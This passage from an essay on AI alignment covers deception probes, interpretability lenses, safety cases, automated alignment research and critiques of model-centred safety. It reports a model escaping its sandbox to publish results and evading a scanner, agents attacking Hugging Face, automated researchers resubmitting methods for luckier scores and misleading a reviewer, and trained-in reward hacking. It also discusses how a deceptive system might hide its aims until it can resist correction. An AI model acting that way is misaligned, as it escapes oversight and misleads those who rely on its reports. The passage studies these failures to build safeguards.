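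3. They find a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones.
4. They calculate the same weighted sum for new responses and flag those with high scores.

The third step can go wrong even when the probe classifies its training data perfectly. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one reflecting deception and the other a theatrical style. In the training data, honest responses are (0, 0), and the lies all come from role-play, so they are (1, 2). A standard probe will weight the two numbers in the ratio 1 to 2, because the groups differ in that direction. In new data, a plainly written lie, (1, 0), scores 1, while an honest but theatrical response, (0, 2), scores 4.

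A general deception probe would have to score lies higher than honest responses across new subjects, new formats and new kinds of deception. Whether existing probes do this depends heavily on how different the new data are. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's true and false answers about 12 geography facts. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

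Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a harder test. Using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other kinds of deception. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they trained a probe on each of the three new datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset.

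| Kind of deception | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same kind of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an insider trade in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denying the insider trade when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the model's activations contained the necessary information in all three cases, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong weights. Yoo and Skapars then looked for better weights using the activations' principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough for a probe trained only on role-play to come close to the right-hand column on the two hardest tests. However, they used labelled examples from the new datasets to choose those components, and developers won't have such examples for situations nobody has foreseen.

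Their other method needs no such labels. For each component, a language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to hold elsewhere. Using only the 19 best-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 for the insider-trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance. Choosing components by their meaning therefore helps, though least on the test that differs most from the training data.

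More varied training data also help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. With standard training, the probes were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models grew. When Kumar added examples in more writing styles, the average AUROC on styles left out of training rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models. The apparent effect of size came from narrow training data, which is encouraging for transfer to more capable models, although a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

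A probe with a high AUROC can still be an unreliable alarm, because AUROC only compares responses within one dataset. If every response in a new setting scores two points higher than before, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set in the old setting may flag every honest response. A probe calibrated on chat answers also has to work after the change from chatbot to agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* excludes internal tools from its criticism and says most of it probably doesn't apply to them, but much the same objection seems to apply to a probe calibrated this way.

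### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that researchers have already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts, called features. It has two stages, an encoder and a decoder:

f = max(0, A × h + a)

ĥ = B × f + b

Here h is the activation, f lists how strongly each feature is present, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. A and B are tables of learned weights, and a and b are lists of learned constants. f usually has many more entries than h. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in f, which keeps most features at zero.

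Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the decoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or from 5 units of the third feature alone, which has a smaller penalty. If many activations lie in that third direction, it probably stands for something the model treats as a single concept. Researchers then read the texts in which the feature is strongest and name the feature.

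To count as general, a sparse autoencoder would have to accurately reconstruct a model's activations on unfamiliar kinds of text while still using few features. Its features would also have to keep their meanings, which accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee because the training objective doesn't involve the names researchers give them. For example, a feature that researchers named "deception" after seeing it activate on fiction might respond to dramatic dialogue but stay at zero when a coding agent quietly fakes a result.

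Autoencoders are harder to transfer to another model. Each one is trained on the activations of one layer of one model, so researchers have to train a new autoencoder for a new model and name its features again. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, they should often find equivalent features in both models.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 ordinary texts to get a single matrix, J, for each layer. To read a new activation h, they compute

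lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm function rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging removes the effects of any one context. The method also needs no examples of deception, so it avoids the main weakness of the role-play probe.

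Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the output. In another, the model chose a sport without naming it. When the researchers swapped the internal vectors for soccer and rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

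To measure how much of the model's activity the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. They conclude that the model has a small workspace for concepts it can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

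They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Later safety training had corrected the model only in chats. When asked for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, with no tests to cheat, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answer. Across 40 coding requests, the lens showed almost none of these words for a version of the model without the harmful training. The lens detected a bad tendency even when it wasn't visible in the model's behaviour. But it showed nothing on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed the problem.

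A second model had learned to exploit biases in the system that rewarded it and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in readings of the model even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. But in both cases, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model and which words to count.

The lens may also help with models that recognise tests. During some evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it otherwise concealed.

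In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, is cautious about that last result because removing a concept may simply make the model less likely to write certain words, which then changes everything it writes afterward.

### Does the lens work on other models?

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the same company built all three models. Nanda's team tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and he says that they replicated the core claims. Several individual experiments gave weaker or different results:

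| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading and swapping concepts in different languages | Replicated |
| Changing the item the model says it has in mind | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Recalling one fact in order to reach another | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
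| Multi-step arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. The recall questions may also have been too easy to show the effect.

Each lens fits only its own model, but the procedure for making one carries over to other models and takes little computing power to repeat. Nanda's team used 25 short texts instead of 1,000. With four texts, the team fitted a lens to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight specialised processors. The results seemed reasonable, though the team didn't check them closely. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, soon offered lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

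A lens can show only concepts that have their own token, so its output also depends on the model's vocabulary. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that the lens showed one meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that English-language models have a similar concept that the lens can't display.

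This limitation may affect the coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditor. According to Nanda, the lens was moderately more useful than sparse autoencoders in some settings but did much worse on reward hacking. He suggests that the word "reward" may be too ambiguous to identify reward hacking.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough for safety. Well-practised skills bypass it, and the researchers say a bad habit might too if training strongly reinforced it. They also can't predict which tasks will use the workspace, or say how the workspace changes with model size.

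### A general science, or tools that work where they were calibrated?

The best argument that these methods are the start of a general science is that the workspace seems to have developed because it is useful, without anyone designing it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human workspace, argue that it emerges in training because it helps with flexible planning. If they are right, other capable models should develop one too, and a method for reading it should keep working as models improve.

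The theory has also led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it could put into words, then changing its response to an interruption should also change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task. They tested it, without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the ethics-related concepts from its workspace, the score rose back to 0.22. Nanda admires the experiment but considers it weak evidence for the theory, because he thinks other theories of how models work could also have suggested it.

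On the more pessimistic reading, each tool works only where researchers calibrated it. The probe results fit this reading well, since a useful detector did little better than guessing once the kind of deception changed. The failed lens experiments on Qwen fit it less clearly, because they have other possible explanations. Gan and colleagues describe research on the theory of language models as scattered across isolated topics, which makes it hard to predict where a tool will stop working.

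The evidence suggests that procedures for building tools carry over better than the finished tools do. Researchers can use the same method to build a probe or a lens for a new model, much as they refit the constants of a scaling law, but they can't assume that a particular probe will detect a new kind of deception. For now, Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them, and expects many false positives.

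False positives would be a serious problem for a general alarm. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a hidden tendency to cheat, and a tool catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 5% of the honest agents. Among 1,000 agents, it would flag about 51, of which about 50 would be honest. A convincing test would fix the lens procedure and the alarm rule in advance, then apply them to models from several developers. Only some of the models would have hidden tendencies, and the people running the tool would not know which ones or what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

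## Could alignment be achieved step by step without general tools?

If a probe or a lens works only where researchers calibrated it, developers could recalibrate it for every new model. Engineers made many dangerous machines safe in roughly this way, by testing a design, seeing how it failed, repairing it, and adding fuses, alarms and inspections that each cover only some failures. Few of these protections came from a general theory of safety, and some researchers expect alignment to progress the same way.

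Several weak protections can add up to a strong one. Suppose a coding agent tries to do something harmful, and an access rule, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of such attempts. If their mistakes are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attempts, one in ten does. The protections therefore need different weaknesses, which is hard to arrange when similar AI models do both the work and much of the checking.

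OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* endorses a step-by-step approach. The company uses several layers of safeguards and learns from releasing models gradually, because it doesn't expect to predict every problem from theory. It also looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, which is close to looking for general tools.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of failure and repair. An internal model that could work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. Its users had told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and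 then followed a benchmark's instructions to publish the results on the website GitHub.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When the company replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

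This repair needed no theory of agency, and the monitor is more general than a list of forbidden commands. But OpenAI tested it on a small set of known situations. The repair also couldn't fully undo the original failure. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but others had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited them. This did no harm because the results were only a faster way to train a small language model. Step-by-step repair works as long as failures are harmless even when they can't be fully undone.

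### The continuity assumption

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's version of the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They accept that some approaches could offer more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, because they find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030. They mainly choose methods that developers can quickly add to current training.

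Their plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't jump sharply while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If a single step led from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. If progress is continuous, developers can test their methods on each generation of systems and discover mistaken assumptions as they appear. On this view, alignment methods still have to transfer to more capable systems, but only to those that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale.

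Continuous progress can still be fast. AI systems may speed up AI research so much that several generations arrive within a short time, leaving people little chance to notice problems and respond. Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to take over more and more safety work, eventually the vast majority of it. Their plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research, so they don't claim that the same methods would work at every level of capability.

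Shah and colleagues also plan for the possibility that training fails. Borrowing from computer security, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. This would let people survive, and therefore learn from, more failures.

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a case for working with existing methods. He argued that people might build AGI by scaling up familiar machine learning, without any new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers could start on its alignment straight away, because they would already know roughly what kind of system it would be. The progress of large neural networks since then has made his premise look much stronger. But methods tested on today's networks may not work on far more capable ones, even if both are the same kind of system.

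### Safety cases

Under a step-by-step plan, someone has to decide whether the next step is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a tool for this from safety-critical industries called a safety case, which is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

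A safety case for a coding agent might argue that the agent is unlikely to do serious damage while it maintains one company's website. Three claims could support that conclusion:

- The agent has no access to customer data.
- A monitor caught 95% of the harmful changes that testers planted.
- Staff can reverse any change within an hour.

The argument applies only to this agent at this company. If the company later gives the agent access to customer data, the first claim becomes false and the company needs a new safety case. Nobody has to show that the agent would be safe everywhere, so this is an alternative to general assurance.

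But the claim about the monitor still depends on transfer, because the planted changes may not resemble what the agent would do. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. One is that the system lacks the ability to do the harm, and the other is that determined testers failed to get past the safeguards. Arguments from inability depend less on assumptions about a system's aims, but fewer of them can be made as systems become more capable.

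OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training in September 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI aspires to make these documents full safety cases, but says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This difficulty is another example of the transfer problem.

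The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean their training data, penalise models that exploit the tests, and attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. A live monitor would automatically pause a run if it detected dangerous behaviour, and tamper-proof records would help investigators afterwards. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which they would not proceed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described layers of protection for internal use and public release.

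### Handing the work to AI systems

If new generations of AI systems arrive quickly, people may not be able to write and check all these fixes themselves, so many researchers hope that each generation will help align the next. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as much as they already speed up the development of their successors.

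Two results from early 2026 are encouraging. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) with very little human help. Anthropic also had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. This task matters because people will be the weaker supervisors if AI systems become more capable than humans.

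The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. It covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. In each attempt, an agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed, and trained the model for about half an hour. The agents weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

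A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. It also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

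The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their fixes generalised fairly well. In every case, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an audit, an AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is stronger evidence than the unseen benchmark, because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

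For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents human ideas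 to start from didn't improve their results.

In another experiment, closer to what the plan requires, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents had been optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate their success. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also only two points apart on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is about two months of progress at the average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

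The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only cheating the monitor found. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In separate work, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, a concern for a plan that relies on teams.

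These agents produced narrow fixes, but they used the same procedure to produce fixes for ten different failures. If developers can generate a new fix in two days, they need a general one less. But they first need to know about the failure and have a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they were rare or minor in weaker models. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than half an hour, and alignment could fall behind capabilities.

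### The first high-stakes attempt

Yudkowsky's main objection to step-by-step plans is that people have to succeed on their first attempt with a system capable of killing everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from a failure. They can practise on weaker systems, but what they learn has to hold in conditions they have never tested.

Soares's comparison with Newtonian mechanics shows how good a theory can look before it fails. At the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 7.8 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by only about one part in three billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the formula gives less than half of the true value. Engineers who had tested the theory only on satellites would have had excellent evidence for it and still missed the distant planet.

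A defender of gradual progress can answer with the same example. If the engineers had raised the speed in stages, they would have found errors of 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and 13% at half the speed of light. They could have seen that something was wrong without knowing about relativity, and then corrected their formula or stopped.

But a payload doesn't hide its errors, and an AI system might. Like Soares's mock dictator, a misaligned system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Its abilities could grow smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly. In that case a long series of good results would not distinguish it from an aligned system. (The sharp left turn would be a sudden change of another kind, and doesn't require any concealment.)

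Weaker systems may also be bad at concealment. OpenAI's long-running model once evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, but it wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing so. Clumsy attempts like this give developers some warning before more competent ones. Developers can't count on that warning, though, because OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

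Developers can also limit a system's authority and increase it slowly. This replaces one dangerous test with many smaller ones, as long as the system can't take more authority than they give it. Developers can misjudge whether it can, even when they are deliberately watching the system, as happened with the model that got out of its sandbox.

### Work that people cannot judge

Handing alignment research to AI systems could also go wrong. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the AI researchers might sabotage the work, or the research might fail to find a solution and everyone would know it. The paper concentrates on a less obvious danger, that the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had succeeded, even though nobody had tried to deceive them.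 If that system then helped align its successor, it could pass on the errors.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. He is especially optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as proofs. Automated researchers could do a great deal of that work first, and the results could help people safely automate "conceptual" research, which is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues' study is the easily checked kind, since it used benchmark scores to determine which methods worked. It is good evidence for the first stage of Carlsmith's plan but offers little evidence about the conceptual research.

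A commenter on the essay doubts that alignment research can ever keep up with capabilities research, because capabilities researchers have objective measures of success, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

That may well be true, but the step-by-step plan needs enough alignment research to be finished before each new step, and developers could arrange that by waiting, even if the two kinds of research aren't equally easy. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company held back its largest planned training run in August 2026 while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Waiting doesn't help, though, with errors that nobody can detect.

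### How large is the last untested step?

Both sides accept that methods can be tested on weaker systems and that a later failure might be impossible to repair. They disagree about how different the first dangerous system will be from the last one that people could safely learn from.

Suppose alignment methods work on systems with a time horizon of 16 hours, and need to keep working until systems can do tasks that take a person about eight working years. That is ten doublings. Suppose also that each doubling has a 5% chance of breaking the methods. Developers test a new system after every doubling until they take a last step of k doublings, after which they can't repair anything. They repair every earlier failure they notice, but miss a share m of them, and those failures persist. The chance that the final system is misaligned is

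1 − (1 − 0.05 × m)^(10 − k) × 0.95^k

| Doublings in the last step (k) | They notice every earlier failure | They notice half | They notice none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 28% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 32% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If developers notice every earlier failure, the risk depends only on the size of the last step. If they notice none, small steps give no protection, because small steps help only by revealing failures in time. Shah and colleagues hope for conditions near the top left of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large last step, or failures that stay hidden until it is too late.

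The 5% is invented, and the real chance might vary from one doubling to the next. Someone who expects a sharp left turn might think that a single doubling has a 90% chance of breaking the methods. If that doubling comes early and the failure is visible, developers can repair the methods or stop. If it comes last, the risk is at least 90% even with the smallest possible step.

Moderately general tools would help a step-by-step plan even if they didn't work on every possible system. In the calculation above, an engineering tool that transferred better would lower the 5%, and an analysis tool that worked on the next generation of systems would raise the share of failures that developers notice.

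Developers could also agree to keep the steps small. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that nobody should pass certain levels of capability without first demonstrating adequate safeguards, and that the first test should be whether people can reliably monitor the model. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Without them, a cautious developer's smaller steps don't prevent a rival from taking a large one.

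Any such agreement needs a way to measure steps. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7. Under the corrected scaling law, ten times as much computing power would lower Chinchilla's perplexity only from about 7.2 to 6.8. Models with slightly different perplexities can differ greatly in ability, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues found with two of their transformer designs. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore allow a large increase in what a system can do, including how well it can hide its aims.

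## Is alignment one technical problem at all?

Both sides in the dispute over step-by-step alignment treat alignment as a technical property that developers can build into a system and then test. Other critics reject that assumption. Some argue that safety depends on how people use a system, or that organisations cause many of the failures. Others object that people disagree about what a system should aim at, and that no engineering method can settle the disagreement.

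### One email, two uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on who will use it and for what. The harm an accident does also depends on the setting. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

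Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for emails like this. Ten come from attackers, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 990. Any rule based on the text alone will refuse the same share of both groups, so stopping nine of the ten attackers means refusing about 891 honest users. Better training can't improve on this, because the model's input doesn't contain the information it needs. A scanner that opens the attachment has that information, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model.

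In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions might require extensive access to personal data. That would break the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs, and would create new ways for the data to leak. They think it is easier to review the hundreds of requests that one account may have made.

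Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong, since some work best in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this. They see some use in aligning models, and they want models to refuse requests for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

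The phishing example is also more about safety than alignment, because a model that writes the email is doing what its user intends, even if its developer would object. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. It is weaker for the coding agent because the agent usually has the context it needs. Editing a test is right if the user has changed the specification and wants the test to match, and wrong if the edit hides a bug, but the user's instructions are in the agent's input. Training can teach the agent to follow them, and a monitor that sees both the instructions and the edit can also tell the two cases apart.

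Context causes more trouble when developers combine systems. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can send outside emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen with only three capabilities (here reading, sending and leaking), and that a map of pairwise dependencies between capabilities can't represent it. Checking each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe, though developers can still check the combination itself. They may have to repeat that check often, because many companies build on another firm's model, which, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, may change outside their control after they have finished their safety case.

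### Do outside defences make alignment tools unnecessary?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to misaligned systems. They think the main protection is again outside the model, in better cybersecurity and the controls organisations already place on important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything serious. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero.

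On this view, the fifth premise, that alignment research has produced far less than capabilities research, depends partly on what people expect the research to do. Alignment research has solved little if the goal is to guarantee that a superintelligent system shares human values. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it has produced a great many ideas for helping developers and operators have fewer accidents, such as models that judge whether a proposed action is safe and agents that learn when to ask a person.

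The paperclip example works because the robot fails where people can see it, but Soares's mock dictator behaves well until he has a real army. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders have advantages, including the ability to examine a system's internals. But existing probes can miss kinds of deception that were not in their training data. Their answer to deception therefore relies partly on analysis tools that transfer to new kinds of deception, which are the sort of tools that proponents of general tools want.

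### What the technical definitions missed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues defined in 2016 with real cases.

Safe exploration means limiting the harm a system does while it learns. Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads put other people at risk in order to collect data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could supervise operators by reviewing their behaviour afterwards, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

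In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Autopilot had the property researchers call safe interruptibility, because the driver could have overridden it. The NTSB found that he relied on it too much and didn't understand its limits, and that the car's monitoring did not keep him engaged.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a lawsuit. They argue that the people who control a system sometimes know it will hurt others and go ahead anyway, whereas the usual definition of side effects concerns those that designers didn't anticipate. They doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if US law protected video records less strongly. Building a model can also do harm before the model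 does anything, for instance when developers collect images of millions of faces for facial recognition or pay people poorly to label disturbing material.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good feedback takes too much time or money to give often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool based on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Then US regulators approved a strikingly effective drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the programme closed, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

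The technical vocabulary describes Watson fairly well, since the guidelines were a proxy for patients' experience and the new drug caused a distribution shift. The two crashes are better evidence for Raji and Dobbe's argument. In both, people had a working way to intervene and didn't use it. A perfect deception detector would be just as useless if a company's staff ignored the alarms. But software that recognised the pedestrian and the truck might have prevented both deaths, so the cases don't show that technical tools are unnecessary.

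Raji and Dobbe picked each case to fit a definition, so the cases can't show how often organisations are mainly to blame. They also left out reward hacking and distribution shift, the two problems on the 2016 list that matter most to the argument for general tools. More recent failures have both technical and organisational causes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face acted against the goals of their assigned tasks while running under reduced safeguards.

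Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to develop safeguards from real cases and keep checking them against new ones, because a theoretical model can misrepresent how engineers make decisions and how other people take part. This challenges Altair's view that agent foundations can be done without experiments, though studying real cases is less useful for a failure that nobody would survive to study.

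### Whose aims?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that differences in values and beliefs are unavoidable, and recommend policies that people with a wide range of values can accept. They are writing about governments, but a developer faces the same difficulty when deciding what a system should do.

Suppose a coding agent finds a security flaw in its employer's product. It could tell only the employer, warn the customers, or publish the flaw. Three people with a stake in the decision rank the options differently:

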